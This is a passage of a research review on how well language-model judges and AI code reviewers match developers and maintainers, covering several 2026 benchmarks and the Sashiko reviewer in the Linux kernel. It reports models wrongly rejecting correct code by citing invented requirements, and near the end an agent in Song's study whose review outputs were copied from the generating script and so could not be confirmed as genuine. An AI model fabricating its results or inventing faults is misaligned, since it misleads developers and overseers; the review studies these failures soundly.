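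The last column shows how often the majority choice of a group of annotators matched the original user's. These rates look much higher than the judges', but each comes from only 30 pairs. The 70% for chat is 21 pairs out of 30, with an interval of roughly 54% to 86%, which includes the best judge's 67.4%. The paper calculates the annotators' lead from the judges' strict accuracy, which gives 22.5 points on completions and 12.4 on chat. (For edits it prints 15.9 points, although its own figures give 19.7.) Measured against the judges' lenient accuracy, the leads shrink to about 15, 11 and 3 points, with the smallest on chat. A majority vote is also a tougher comparison for the judges than one person's opinion would be.

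The annotators' results also suggest that nobody could predict these choices very well. If a typical user agrees with most other developers 70% of the time, a judge that always picked the option most developers prefer would score only 70%. Some users may have had good reasons that weren't visible to the judges or annotators, such as a convention elsewhere in the project. Others may have chosen in a hurry. For completions, Mittal and colleagues kept only the cases in which the user took the second suggestion, because people sometimes accept the first without looking at the other.

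### What the judges weigh differently

TRACE can also estimate which qualities influence developers and judges. Mittal and colleagues had GPT-4o describe differences between answers, had three engineers explain their own choices, and used a model to merge the results into a list of qualities. GPT-5.1 then compared the two answers in each pair on every quality. In simplified form, its score *x* is 1 if the second answer has more of the quality, −1 if the first has more, and 0 if they are equal. They fitted a logistic regression to the developers' choices and another to each judge's:

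log(odds of choosing the second answer) = β₁*x*₁ + β₂*x*₂ + ...

Each weight β describes how strongly a quality is associated with an answer being chosen. Suppose the weight of clarity is 0.8 for developers and 0.2 for a judge, so the judge underweights clarity relative to developers. If the second answer is clearer and the two are otherwise equal, the odds that a developer picks it are e^0.8, or about 2.2 to 1, while the odds that the judge does are about 1.2 to 1.

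Judges and developers weighted eight qualities significantly differently. On completions, judges gave more weight than developers did to whether the code was functionally and logically sound, and less to whether it was explicit and clear. They also undervalued clarity in edits. In chat, they overvalued explanations of the code and undervalued detail specific to the user's problem. In one pair of completions, the code had to count how long a stock price had been no higher than each day's price. One version set the first day's result explicitly, while the other left it to the loop. The user chose the explicit version, but five of the eight judges that gave a consistent answer chose the other.

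These weights don't prove what caused a choice, and they depend on a model's assessment of each quality. They also depend on how consistently people choose. Logistic regression produces smaller weights when choices are noisier, so if developers choose less consistently than judges, the judges will appear to overweight whatever both groups like. This could explain part of the judges' emphasis on working code, but not their low weight on clarity, because noise in the developers' choices would shrink the developers' weight on clarity and make the judges' weight look higher by comparison.

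### Checking explicit rules

Judges did better in *ProjDevBench* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 20 programming projects, mostly in C++, from a platform for university courses. Tests make up 80% of each score and a code review makes up the other 20%. Scripts check simple rules, such as a ban on certain libraries. A model judge checks rules that are harder to script, such as that a bookstore program must not keep its main data permanently in memory, and rates how readable and well organised the code is.

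Several people reviewed the same submissions as the model judge, using the same criteria. The judge's decision on whether a submission broke a rule matched the majority's 85.2% of the time, with a kappa of 0.710. Its readability scores correlated strongly with the reviewers' average.

The two figures for rules imply a chance agreement of about 0.49, so violations must have made up roughly half of the sample, though they are probably rarer in everyday use. If one submission in ten broke a rule, and the judge correctly classified 85.2% of both good and bad submissions, only 39% of the submissions it flagged would actually break a rule. The validation also compares the judge only with pooled human ratings, not with a held-out person.

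### Graders for one project or task

A general-purpose judge lacks information about what a particular project's maintainers care about. Several groups have tried to supply this by writing separate criteria for each task or taking them from the project's own guidelines. Gerek and colleagues, for example, use an agent that explores the repository to produce their rubrics. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark from the AI company Cognition that measures whether a maintainer would merge an agent's change. Heiner and colleagues, at the data company Surge AI, give agents the vague requests that senior engineers receive.

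*Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions* (Lu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) turned recorded conversations between developers and coding agents into tasks. Its public benchmark, CropChat, has 242 of them. In *MathlibPR* (Xie, Liu and Zhang, 2026), models reviewed changes to Mathlib, a large library of computer-checked mathematics.

| Grader | Who wrote the criteria | Who judged | Human check |
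|---|---|---|---|
| Repository-grounded rubrics (Gerek and colleagues) | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4, without tools | None (compared with tests) |
| FrontierCode | Maintainers of each project | Tests, scripts and a language model | Several people review each task, but Cognition gives no rate of agreement between judge and maintainers |
| sudo L7 | Senior software engineers | GPT-6 Sol, with tools | Engineers' verdicts compared with those of three other models |
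| CropChat | GPT-5.6 Sol | DeepSeek V4 Flash, three times | Engineers reviewed the criteria for a related benchmark, not the verdicts |
| MathlibPR | The researchers, from Mathlib's own guides | Several models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 as agents | Compared with maintainers' merge decisions |

### When people write the criteria

For FrontierCode, maintainers of 36 open-source projects wrote 150 tasks and spent more than 40 hours on each. They marked some criteria as blockers, and a change that fails any blocker scores zero. Tests and scripts check most of what a program can check. For example, a test that the agent wrote has to fail on the old code, since otherwise it doesn't test the change. A model grader assesses qualities such as readability and whether the code follows the project's conventions.

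One task asks for a function, `LOG_WARNING()`, that every warning in the project should use. Some warnings have several lines. In simplified form, the maintainer wanted the first version below, and Claude Opus 4.8 consistently wrote the second:

```cpp
// Passes
LOG_WARNING() << "First line\n"
              << "Second line\n";

// Fails
LOG_WARNING() << "First line\n";
std::cerr << "Second line\n";
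```

Both versions print the same text to the same place. But if someone later makes `LOG_WARNING()` write to a file, the second version will send only the first line there. Tests of the current behaviour can't detect this problem. Foreseeing it takes experience, but once a maintainer has written the criterion, anyone who reads the code can check whether the code meets it.

Cognition tests its rubrics fairly thoroughly. Each rubric's author tries to get a high score with a deliberately bad solution, then writes a valid but unusual solution to see whether the rubric wrongly rejects it. The author also writes four solutions of different quality, which should receive clearly different scores. These tests would expose a judge that often misapplied the criteria, but they don't show how often its verdicts on new code from an agent differ from a maintainer's. In its announcement, Cognition claims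 an 81% improvement over other benchmarks, but describes this in one place as fewer false positives than SWE-Bench Pro and in another as fewer misclassifications of any kind than leading benchmarks. It also doesn't say there who decided which solutions were good.

Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* describes a later version that also combines hidden tests with a maintainer's rubric. FrontierCode 2.0 followed in October 2026. According to Heiner and colleagues, it puts more weight on requirements that an agent should infer from the instructions and the existing code. The agent isn't told these requirements explicitly, but the judge has a list of them.

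In sudo L7, each task's author also gives the judge notes on the codebase that cite specific files and lines. One request asked for a way to split charitable donations between organisations. The app could already do this, but Claude Opus 5.5 built a new interface and database structure, which passed 267 tests. This is the same flaw as in version 1 of the e-mail function, on a much larger scale. A judge that saw only the new code might well have rated it highly, but the rubric has a criterion for whether the agent pointed out the existing feature.

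The comparison between judges and engineers covers five tasks that two engineers had both labelled:

| Agreement with the first engineer | Second engineer | Gemini 4 Argon | Claude Fable 5.1 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdicts on single criteria (293) | 85% | 85% | 86% | 86% |
| Better of two attempts (15 pairs) | 14 | 14 | 13 | 9 |

This is the most encouraging result so far, because it compares the judges with another engineer and uses strong recent models. But the reported agreement is probably inflated. Where the three models were unanimous, both engineers saw that verdict before giving their own, which may have drawn them towards it. The percentages also include agreement by chance, which would be high if most of the verdicts were passes. The three models don't include GPT-6 Sol, the judge the benchmark uses.

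A judge and an engineer can agree on most individual criteria and still disagree on the whole attempt. In sudo L7, an attempt has to meet about six essential criteria on average. If the judge and engineer agreed on each one 85% of the time, independently, they would agree on all six only 38% of the time. They would reach the same overall verdict more often than that, because both may fail an attempt for different reasons. GPT-6 Astra matched the engineer on as many criteria as the other two judges did, but on only 9 of the 15 comparisons between attempts. That could be due to chance, because with so few comparisons the 95% interval runs from 32% to 84%.

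### When a model writes the criteria

Gerek and colleagues' rubrics cost far less than 40 hours of a maintainer's time. The score is meant to estimate how fully a patch meets the requirements a knowledgeable maintainer would set, but no maintainer set any for the study. The researchers used test results both to tune the prompt for writing the rubrics and to check the scores, so the study can't show whether developers would agree with the criteria.

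Their case studies show that errors can come from the judge as well as the rubric. One task was to set a new default value for file permissions in the web framework Django. Four patches made the same effective change to the settings and nothing else, but the judge gave three of them 0.76 and the fourth 0.24. The judge was inconsistent even though the requirement was explicit and the answer was visible in the patch.

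In another Django task, the rubric caught an error that the tests had missed. The patch was supposed to stop a default sort order from affecting how a database query groups its results, but it also did this for sort orders that the programmer had explicitly requested. One criterion covered this case, and the patch scored 0.083, while the project's own solution scored 0.958. But most of the difference came from other criteria, some of which required the project's particular method or were judged incorrectly. The rubrics also distinguish passing from failing patches better when the passing ones resemble the project's solution. The probability of ranking a passing patch above a failing one is 0.872 for those that resemble it and 0.763 for those written differently. A rubric that penalises unfamiliar solutions could misclassify original code as low-quality.

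CropChat has a safeguard against unreasonable criteria. GPT-5.6 Sol writes a rubric for clarity, design and fit with the repository. DeepSeek V4 Flash then scores the change three times, giving each category a score from 0 to 2, where 0 means a flaw serious enough to block a merge and 1 means acceptable. To pass, a change needs a median total of at least 3, and no category may receive a 0 more than once. A change that scores 1 in every category each time therefore passes, while one that scores 2, 1 and 0 in the same categories each time fails despite having the same total.

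Lu, Zeng and colleagues kept a task in the benchmark only if the solution that the developer committed in the original session, usually written with an agent's help, passed the task's rubric. Of 309 such solutions, 34 failed, either because the code was poor or because the rubric or the judge was too harsh. This check removes some rubrics that hardly anyone could satisfy, but it can't detect a judge that is too lenient, since a judge that approved everything would pass every solution.

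The quality check shows signs of leniency. It rejected 2.1% of the agents' changes that had passed CropChat's tests. The maintainers in METR's study would have sent back about half of the changes that passed the tests, though partly because the code didn't work properly. On a related benchmark from one company's large codebase, the quality check rejected 12.6%. Four of that company's engineers reviewed a sample of the rubrics and endorsed 97% to 99.6% of the criteria, depending on the category. They had written the original code, so they were well placed to recognise a bad criterion, but they did not check whether the judge had applied them correctly.

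### Working code that maintainers sent back

MathlibPR comes closest to isolating the part of quality that tests don't cover. Mathlib is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every proof, and Xie and colleagues used only changes that had passed the project's automatic build checks. Reviewers therefore mostly had to judge whether a result was general enough, duplicated something in the library, had a suitable name and followed the project's style.

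The benchmark contains 15,895 versions of proposed changes. A version counts as ready if the maintainers merged it, and as not ready if the author revised it before the merge or the project never merged it. The agents assessed eight aspects of quality and gave an overall verdict. They could read the repository but not the reviewers' comments. On a balanced sample of 1,000 versions, Codex with GPT-5.4 correctly identified 92% of the versions that were ready and 12% of those that were not. Its average accuracy was 52%, while an agent that called everything ready would score 50%.

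Giving the models more information helped little. Xie and colleagues first gave them the change and Mathlib's guidelines, then added warnings from automatic checks, and finally the author's description. These additions doubled a small DeepSeek model's average recognition rate across ready and unready versions, from 18.1% to 36.0%. (Both averages are below 50% because uncertain and unusable answers count as errors.) But its rate for unready versions fell from 3.5% to 2.3%, so the gain came mostly from approving more versions.

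Like other merge decisions, these labels reflect more than quality. For instance, an author may revise a good first version to add another theorem. Xie and colleagues also report no results for human reviewers given the same information. If experienced Mathlib reviewers did little better than 52%, the result would be better evidence about the labels than about the models.

### Does the hypothesis hold?

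The hypothesis fits the findings that model graders do well on explicit rules and single criteria but poorly on developers' choices and readiness to merge, and that TRACE's judges gave too little weight to clarity. The age of the models probably doesn't fully explain the contrast. TRACE's judges date from 2025 or earlier and sudo L7's from 2026, but ProjDevBench appeared in February 2026, so its judge can't have been one of the newest models, yet it did well on rules.

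Other findings fit less well. ProjDevBench's judge also did well on readability, which is largely a matter of taste. Readability may have been easy to judge there because the programs differed greatly in quality, whereas the typical pair of completions in TRACE differed by only about five lines. Two judges that combine several verdicts also rated the readability of Java methods about as well as a held-out student. Judges also make many mistakes on explicit requirements, as the four Django patches show.

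A better version of the hypothesis may be that judges do well when someone has already turned a matter of quality into a specific question and given them the information needed to answer it. The `LOG_WARNING()` criterion is about taste and future change, yet it is easy to apply. A judge can also easily check whether version 1 of the e-mail function calls `normalize_email`. To decide whether the function is good, however, it must first find the helper and identify the failure to use it as a problem. Gerek and colleagues cite direct evidence from one experiment by Shi and colleagues, in which a judge agreed less with human raters when using a model's rubric than when using a version that developers had revised.

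If this is right, a team can use models to enforce standards it has already worked out, but should not assume that the models will work out those standards themselves. Much of sudo L7's success would also be due to the engineers who wrote the criteria.

One experiment could test both the original hypothesis and the revised one. A few maintainers of one project would each review the same working changes, answering both specific questions ("Does this duplicate an existing function?") and an open one ("Would you merge this?"). A model judge would answer the same questions, and researchers would compare it with a held-out maintainer on each. The original hypothesis predicts that the judge will fall further behind the maintainer on questions of taste than on explicit requirements, and the revised one that it will fall further behind on the open question. If the gaps were equally large, or if the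 judge matched the maintainer on everything, both hypotheses would be wrong. Gemini 4 Argon's 14 matches out of 15 on the better of two attempts are slight evidence against both, though it had the engineers' criteria to work from.

Heiner and colleagues could run an easier test with their existing data. Their criteria carry labels such as functional correctness, engineering craft and practical judgment, so they could report agreement separately for each. If agreement were as high for craft as for correctness, taste itself would not be the problem.

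The claim about future change is the least tested, because none of these studies measured what happened when someone later had to modify the code. An experiment like Patel and colleagues', in which an agent makes the same later change to different implementations, could measure this. Developers and model judges would first rate the implementations without seeing the change. If the judges' ratings predicted how hard the change was as well as the developers' did, that part of the hypothesis would be wrong, even if the two groups disagreed about which code looked better.

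## How well do AI reviewers find what is wrong in pull requests?

Model judges do best when someone has already written down what to check, but an AI reviewer has to work out for itself what might be wrong with a proposed change.

### From a change to a comment

Sashiko is an open-source system that reviews changes to the Linux kernel. According to its documentation, the Linux Foundation's *sashiko 0.2.5*, a language model receives the patch, related files and earlier commits, and reviews the patch in eleven stages. In the first seven, it looks for problems with the overall design, the match between the code and its description, the flow of execution, memory, locking, security and hardware. The eighth stage merges duplicate concerns. The ninth compares them with concerns the model considered and dismissed, and keeps only those the code supports. The tenth tries to verify the remaining concerns,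 filters out false alarms and estimates severity. The last writes a polite email with comments beside the relevant lines.

On version 1 of the e-mail function, the early stages of such a system might produce four candidates: the pointless emptiness check, the comments that repeat the code, the second copy of the tidying rule, and a possible crash if a user record has no "active" field. If every record in the project has that field, the filter should drop the fourth. The most useful comment would read something like this:

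```
active_emails(), at "stripped_email = email.strip()":
This repeats normalize_email(). Call the helper instead,
or a later change to one copy will miss the other.
```

A judge may correctly give version 1 a low score without finding the helper. A reviewer has to find the helper, say where the problem is and persuade the author that it matters. It also has to decide when to stop without being given the number of problems. This makes reviewers harder to test than judges. Researchers can test a judge by comparing its scores with human scores, but to measure a reviewer's recall they need a complete list of the problems in a change, and to measure its precision somebody has to check every comment.

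### Comparing comments with people's comments

*SWE-PRBench* (Kumar, 2026) is built from the comments that human reviewers left on 350 merged pull requests from 65 open-source repositories. It excludes pull requests on which bots wrote more than 30% of the comments. Kumar tested eight models on a sample of 100 pull requests, and used another model, GPT-5.2, to decide whether each AI comment described the same problem as a human one.

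| Model | Human-flagged issues found | Comments judged fabricated | Score with the change only | Score with the most context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 31.2% | 31.5% | 0.181 | 0.118 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 30.6% | 34.6% | 0.172 | 0.126 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 30.5% | 35.3% | 0.170 | 0.135 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 29.7% | 22.7% | 0.190 | 0.122 |
| Mistral Small | 25.7% | 25.1% | 0.131 | 0.091 |
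| Llama 3.3 70B | 22.3% | 41.7% | 0.088 | 0.065 |
| GPT-4o | 22.0% | 19.3% | 0.134 | 0.090 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 21.0% | 35.3% | 0.110 | 0.093 |

The first column of results is for models that saw the change and a short summary of it. The paper's abstract gives a range of 15% to 31%, but its detailed results start at 21%. The second column is an average over three amounts of context. The scores combine recall, precision and several other terms, with deductions for fabricated and repetitive comments.

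Kumar did not test how many of the issues a second human reviewer would find, so it is hard to judge whether finding 31% is poor. The prompt also restricted how many human comments the models could match. It called for four to six issues per pull request, so a model that followed it could match at most six of the comments on a pull request that had 25. Those issues were limited to production bugs, things to fix before merging and credible risks, while human reviewers also comment on names and structure. All eight models are now well behind the strongest available.

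The drop with added context is surprising, because people usually review better when they can see the surrounding code. Kumar argues that the models fail to keep their attention on the changed lines, but the extra context may instead have pushed out part of the change. The largest prompt had only about 2,500 tokens, 500 more than the smallest, and Kumar aimed to give 40% of it, about 1,000 tokens, to the changed code. That is too little for many of these pull requests, which add 218 lines on average. The models also had no tools, so the result is weak evidence about agents that search the repository for what they need.

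### When nobody else made the comment

GPT-5.2 sorted the AI comments into three classes. A confirmed comment matches a human one, a fabricated comment is factually wrong or refers to code that isn't there, and a plausible comment is correct as far as GPT-5.2 can tell but matches no human comment. Kumar doesn't count plausible comments as hallucinations, since human reviewers miss things too. But they earn no credit, and an AI reviewer loses points if more than 70% of its comments are plausible ones. A comment that identifies a serious bug the human reviewers missed is therefore counted the same as a correct but trivial remark that they didn't make.

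A comment's class also depends on the judge. A blind check of 30 of GPT-5.2's labels agreed with 25 of them (kappa 0.75). Claude Sonnet 4.6 reclassified 127 comments and agreed with GPT-5.2 on 78.7% of them (kappa 0.616). If a judge fails to recognise that two differently worded comments describe the same problem, the reviewer gets no credit for finding it, and its comment looks like an extra one.

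When an AI reviewer's comment matches no human comment, the human comments alone can't show whether the AI is mistaken or has found a problem that the human reviewers missed. Someone has to examine the code, for instance by finding an input that makes it fail, asking its author, or waiting to see whether developers fix it later.

### Why half the flags can be wrong

Suppose a project receives 1,000 pull requests, of which 100 are slop, and a detector is right 90% of the time on both kinds. It flags 90 of the 100 bad pull requests. It also flags 10% of the 900 good ones, which is another 90. Half of its flags are wrong, although it is "90% accurate". The general formula is:

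precision = *pr* / (*pr* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

Here *p* is the share of slop, *r* the recall and *f* the share of good pull requests that the detector flags. With the same detector, precision changes a great deal with the amount of slop:

| Slop among 1,000 pull requests | Bad ones flagged | Good ones flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 99 | 8% |
| 100 | 90 | 90 | 50% |
| 300 | 270 | 70 | 79% |
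| 500 | 450 | 50 | 90% |

The last row corresponds to a benchmark with equal numbers of good and bad examples, and most projects probably have a very different mix. With 100 bad pull requests, raising recall from 90% to 100% would raise precision only from 50% to 53%. Cutting *f* from 10% to 1% instead would raise precision to 91%.

Reviewers that look for many kinds of problem have more chances to raise a false alarm. If each of seven passes had an independent 5% chance of raising a false alarm on a good change, 30% of good changes would receive at least one. This is why Sashiko has several stages that discard concerns.

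### Do reviewers reject good code?

Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, measured false alarms on short Python functions. They took correct and buggy solutions to the same problems from three benchmarks and asked five models whether each met its written requirement. The first prompt asked only for yes or no, the second also asked for an explanation, and the third asked for an explanation and a fix. On the HumanEval benchmark, GPT-4o wrongly rejected 26.2% of the correct programs with the first prompt and 73.2% with the third. It accepted fewer buggy programs with the third prompt, but it had accepted only 2.4% of them with the first.

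Jin and Chen call the wrongful rejection of correct code overcorrection. They sorted 4,190 explanations that models gave for such rejections and found that 48.2% cited a general logic error, usually without an example that would show it. Another 14.1% relied on an invented requirement, 13.2% cited a boundary error, such as `<` in place of `<=`, and 11.7% relied on a misreading of the requirement. Few concerned style or speed. Asking a model for a fix may make it more likely to report an error in correct code.

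Newer models do this much less, and some of their rejections that were counted as wrong turn out to be right. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (Farrag, 2026) repeated the experiment in November with six recent models, mostly small and fast ones such as GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5. Farrag also checked the benchmarks. One benchmark had 533 pairs of programs that covered only 91 different problems, and its released test code defined checks but never ran them. After an audit with stronger tests, Farrag looked for inputs that would break the 424 remaining "correct" programs and found that 79 were defective.

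| Share of "correct" programs rejected | Verdict only | With explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|
| Jin and Chen's five models, original labels | 41.9% | 60.7% |
| Farrag's six models, original labels | 14.9% | 20.3% |
| Farrag's models, after the audit | 10.6% | 16.0% |
| Farrag's models, after removing programs shown to be defective | 3.7% | 5.9% |

The third row also adds Java programs, so the audit doesn't account for all of its difference from the second row. The last row may be slightly too low because Farrag searched hardest for defects in programs that the models had rejected. Still, a systematic check of rejected programs exposed 39 new defects, and in 29 of them a model that rejected the program had named the actual fault. Under the original labels, those finds would have counted as false alarms.

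Asking for an explanation and a fix still makes the models reject more correct programs, though the increase is smaller than Jin and Chen's results suggested. If 10 of 100 programs are buggy, Farrag estimates that the models would reject 9.9 of the buggy ones with either prompt, along with 3.3 correct programs with the short prompt and 5.3 with the long one. About a third of the long prompt's rejections would therefore be wrong, even though its false-alarm rate is only 5.9%. The developer does learn where the fault is supposed to be. Two model judges found that 99.5% of the explanations for correct rejections identified the planted bug, although no person checked their verdicts.

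Larger models appear to reject fewer correct programs. On the audited programs, Claude Opus 5.5 rejected 3.8% of the correct ones with the long prompt, and Claude Haiku 5.5 rejected 18.6%. Models also differ far more in how often they raise false alarms than in how often they miss bugs. In a test by Mahmud, cited by Farrag, twelve current models rejected between 2% and 59% of correct hardware designs, while all but one missed at most 3.5% of the buggy ones. If 100 of 1,000 changes were bad and a reviewer found 97 of them, 84% of its flags would be right with a 2% false-alarm rate, and 15% with a 59% rate.

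Whether running code settles such questions depends on which code the reviewer runs. Farrag gave the audited HumanEval programs to OpenAI's Codex agent with GPT-6.2 Astra and allowed it to run Python. The agent caught all 157 buggy programs but rejected 26 of the 143 correct ones (18.2%), though some of these rejections may have been justified too. It ran commands in 171 of its reviews, and in 168 of those it first replaced the program with its own fix and ran only that. Those runs could show that the fix worked, but not that the original program was broken.

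Jin and Chen propose a filter that runs both the original program and the fix. It overturns the rejection if both pass the tests and give the same outputs on further inputs, or if only the fix fails. On HumanEval, the filter cut wrongful rejections from 54.8% to 16.3%, averaged over their five models. In Farrag's experiment, it removed only 62 of 195 wrongful rejections, partly because many of the other fixes changed what the program did.

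Comparing behaviour is a good way to check claims about bugs, but this filter would reject valid objections to slop, because a good fix for a maintainability problem normally leaves behaviour unchanged. For example, versions 1 and 2 of the e-mail function behave the same, so if a reviewer objected to version 1 and proposed version 2, the filter would reject the objection.

### Reviewing again

Having a model review a change twice can find more errors, but it can also produce more false findings. *More Rounds, More Noise* (Song, 2026) tested this with Claude Opus 4.6 on 30 texts, ten of them code and the rest technical documents and presentation scripts. Each text contained five planted errors. A single review found 2.64 of them on average and produced 5.23 false findings. In another version, the reviewer asked the author questions, and a new session then reviewed the text with the answers.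 This found 3.03 errors on average and produced 8.47 false findings. Recall rose from 0.53 to 0.61, while precision fell from 0.30 to 0.20.

Song's explanation is that a model asked to find more problems will report some even when it has run out of real ones. In one code sample, the second round produced seven new findings, but only one was genuine. The others were guesses about performance, style suggestions and hypothetical edge cases. In a pilot, reviewers told to check the author's answers began to criticise the conversation instead of the text.

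Song concludes that one round of review is best, but the results suggest that the method of combining reviews matters more than the number of rounds. Pooling all findings from two independent reviews gave the worst F1 score, which combines precision and recall (0.263, against 0.376 for one review). Keeping only findings that at least two of three independent reviews had made gave the best (0.393). Pooling keeps every false alarm that either review raises, while a vote removes those that occur only once. However, a vote also removes real problems that only one review noticed, and its small gain over a single review requires three times as many reviews. Many mistakes also recur. When Farrag's models had two chances to judge the same correct program, they withdrew only 28 of 167 initial rejections.

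Some of the findings Song counts as false may be real problems that nobody planted, as with Kumar's plausible comments. A manual check of 20 borderline cases found none misclassified this way. Song also counts repeated reports of one error as wrong when calculating precision. Without that penalty, precision would be about 0.34 for one review and 0.26 for two, so it would still fall with a second review.

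In real projects, a second round of review usually follows a revision by the author. *From Static to Dynamic* (2026) tested how models handle this with MCR-Bench, a benchmark of reviews that last up to ten rounds. Most models got worse as the rounds went on. A typical error was to stop mentioning a defect the author had not yet fixed, which the author could easily mistake for approval.

### Sashiko and the kernel developers

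Roman Gushchin, an engineer at Google, introduced the AI reviewer Sashiko to Linux kernel developers on 17 March 2026. It ran on Gemini 3.1 Pro and reviewed every patch sent to several of the kernel's mailing lists. Gushchin (2026) reported in *Introduce Sashiko (agentic review of Linux kernel changes)* that it found 53% of the bugs in a set of 1,000 recent issues, up from just over 30% a couple of months earlier. The set came from "Fixes:" tags, which developers use to record that a commit repairs an earlier one. Human reviewers had missed all of these bugs.

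That does not make Sashiko better than human reviewers, because the set leaves out every bug that people caught before merging, and Sashiko might have missed some of those. The set also contains only known bugs, so it can't show how often Sashiko flags good code. Gushchin called false positives much harder to measure and asked for a vetted set of perfect commits to measure them with. Lorenzo Stoakes (2026), who helps maintain the kernel's memory management, replied that such commits may not exist. The Linux Foundation now puts the false-positive rate "well within" 20%, based on limited manual checks, and says that most of the false positives are a grey area.

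Developers soon disagreed about who should do the checking. The news site LWN reported in *The role of LLMs in patch review* that Andrew Morton, the lead maintainer for memory management, proposed requiring authors to respond to Sashiko's comments, and that Stoakes and others objected. In the first reply to Gushchin, Stoakes called Sashiko "definitely very useful" and planned to fix bugs it had found, but considered it noisier than an earlier set of review prompts run through Claude. Days later, in an exchange quoted by Pedro Falcato (2026), Stoakes put the noise at about 50% and suggested waiting until more than 90% of the output was useful.

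Morton answered with numbers, which Stoakes quoted on 24 March. Morton had searched for his own emails that mentioned Sashiko and counted the replies:

| Author's reply | Emails |
|---|---|
| The patch needs changes | 22 |
| No changes needed | 2 |
| Unclear | 1 |
| No reply yet | 10 to 15 |

A few more authors said that their patch was fine but other code needed changing. Excluding these cases, authors agreed to make changes in 88% of the cases where they replied. If none of the unanswered emails led to changes, the rate would be 55% to 63%. Morton may also have tended to write about the reviews that looked most convincing.

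The larger problem is that Morton's hit rate is counted per review rather than per comment, a point that Brian Exelbierd's *What's Actually in a Sashiko Review?* (2026) attributes to Stoakes. If one of a review's four comments leads to a change, the review counts as a hit, even though the code's author still had to read and reject the other three. Morton's count and Stoakes's complaint can therefore both be accurate.

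Exelbierd also looked at comments about code that the patch had not changed. Most reviews had none, but those with any often had several. Even when correct, these comments may annoy an author who didn't write that code. A reviewer that looks for slop can hardly avoid them, since it has to read beyond the patch.

Morton wanted patch authors to handle the extra work. In an email that Theodore Tso (2026) quoted, Morton described Sashiko as "primarily an author tool" and compared it to checkpatch, the kernel's style-checking script. One workflow suggested in the original discussion would give the author 24 hours after posting a patch to read the AI review and perhaps prepare a new version before anyone else spent time on it. This would protect maintainers' time, which is scarcer. But an inexperienced author is less able to recognise a wrong comment and may change working code to satisfy it. Tso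 pointed out that authors can run Sashiko privately before posting if they pay for the model themselves.

A tool can become nearly compulsory without a formal rule. In May, Sashiko could not review a series of patches by Yury Norov because it didn't track the version of the code they were based on. Morton suggested moving them to a version it did track, and Norov asked whether Sashiko was now mandatory. Morton (2026) replied that, to his knowledge, no team had required it, "but boy it's helpful". Ferreira (2026) reports in *Linus Torvalds rebukes anti-AI stances in the Linux kernel code review process* that in July Torvalds, who created Linux, rejected opposition to AI in kernel review during a dispute that Sashiko had set off.

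Kernel developers may be unusually willing to act on AI comments, since a kernel bug can be serious and Morton was personally asking them to reply. Farrag cites Lin and colleagues' study of open-source projects, in which developers rejected most of the AI agents' comments. The share of comments that developers act on is an imperfect measure of the comments' quality, because developers may ignore a correct comment when they are busy or accept a pointless one because that is quicker than arguing.

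### Bugs are not the same as slop

Nearly all of this evidence concerns bugs. Jin and Chen and Farrag asked only whether programs met their requirements, and Sashiko's 53% is its recall on bugs that someone later fixed. Commits that clean up a duplicated helper or a needlessly long function seldom carry a "Fixes:" tag. Only the first of Sashiko's seven passes over a patch explicitly looks for design flaws. The human comments in Kumar's study probably include many about maintainability, but Kumar groups them by where in the code the evidence lies and does not separate bugs from poor structure.

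A reviewer could be good at finding bugs and bad at judging code quality. A claim about a bug can often be tested with a single input, and so can a claim that two functions do the same thing, but no input will show that a name is unclear or an abstraction unnecessary. A model can also make almost any number of such remarks about acceptable code, so repeated rounds of review may do even more harm here than with Song's planted errors.

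Song's method could be adapted to measure this. Researchers would take changes that several maintainers of a project consider clean and plant one known maintainability problem in half of them, such as a copy of an existing helper or a layer of code that does nothing. The share of planted problems that the reviewer found would be its recall. Maintainers who did not know which changes had been altered would then decide whether they would want the author to act on each of the reviewer's other comments.

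## What goes wrong when the grader resembles the model that wrote the code?

A model that grades its own code, or code from a related model, can go wrong in two separate ways. It may rate the code higher than it deserves, which is called self-preference when the code is its own and family preference when a related model wrote it. It may also miss a defect because of the same blind spot that led the author to introduce the defect.

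Version 1 of the e-mail function could benefit from both the preference and the blind spot. A model that tends to comment every step may give version 1 credit for its comments. A model that doesn't look for existing helpers when it writes code may not look for them when it reviews code either, and so miss the second copy of the tidying rule. If the comments were deleted, the model could no longer give credit for them, but it could still miss the duplicate. A judge can have the blind spot without any preference for its own style, since it would miss a duplicated rule in anybody's code.

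### Where models enter the chain

Besides writing and judging code, models now draft rubrics, supply the labels that researchers use to check judges, and repair code that a judge has rejected.

| Where a model enters | What this does to independence |
|---|---|
| Code | The author's habits determine which style and which oversights the judge will meet |
| Rubric | Every judge that applies the rubric inherits its omissions, whichever company made the judge |
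| Labels | A judge earns credit for repeating the labelling model's mistakes |
| Judge | A judge related to the author may favour its style or miss what it missed |
| Repair | Defects that the judge can't see stay in the code, and its approval of the repaired version adds little evidence |

Using models from different companies doesn't necessarily make these stages independent. In Gerek and colleagues' study, GPT-5.4 judged patches by criteria that Claude Sonnet 4.6 had written, so a requirement that Claude left out would not affect GPT-5.4's verdict. Models can also influence human labels. When the three models in sudo L7 agreed on a verdict, the engineers saw it before giving their own.

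In the worst case, one model writes the code, the rubric and the labels, then judges and repairs the code. Suppose it writes version 1 without searching for an existing helper, leaves helpers out of its rubric, and labels version 1 as clean. As judge, it gives the same verdict. After its repair deletes the pointless emptiness check, the score is higher and the judge agrees perfectly with the labels, but the project still has two copies of the rule. Training the model on these scores would reinforce the error. Exposing the error requires information that doesn't come from the model, such as a maintainer's knowledge of the helper or a bug report after a developer changes only one copy.

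Researchers can create such circles by accident. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) compared reviews by the same model with reviews by other models, again on 30 texts with five planted errors each. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the texts, planted the errors and did the same-model reviews, and an agent copied those reviews into result files. When Song audited the files, 92% of the descriptions in one run appeared word for word in the script that had written them. Song could not confirm that the reviews were genuine and excluded the run.

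### Why a higher score for its own code proves little

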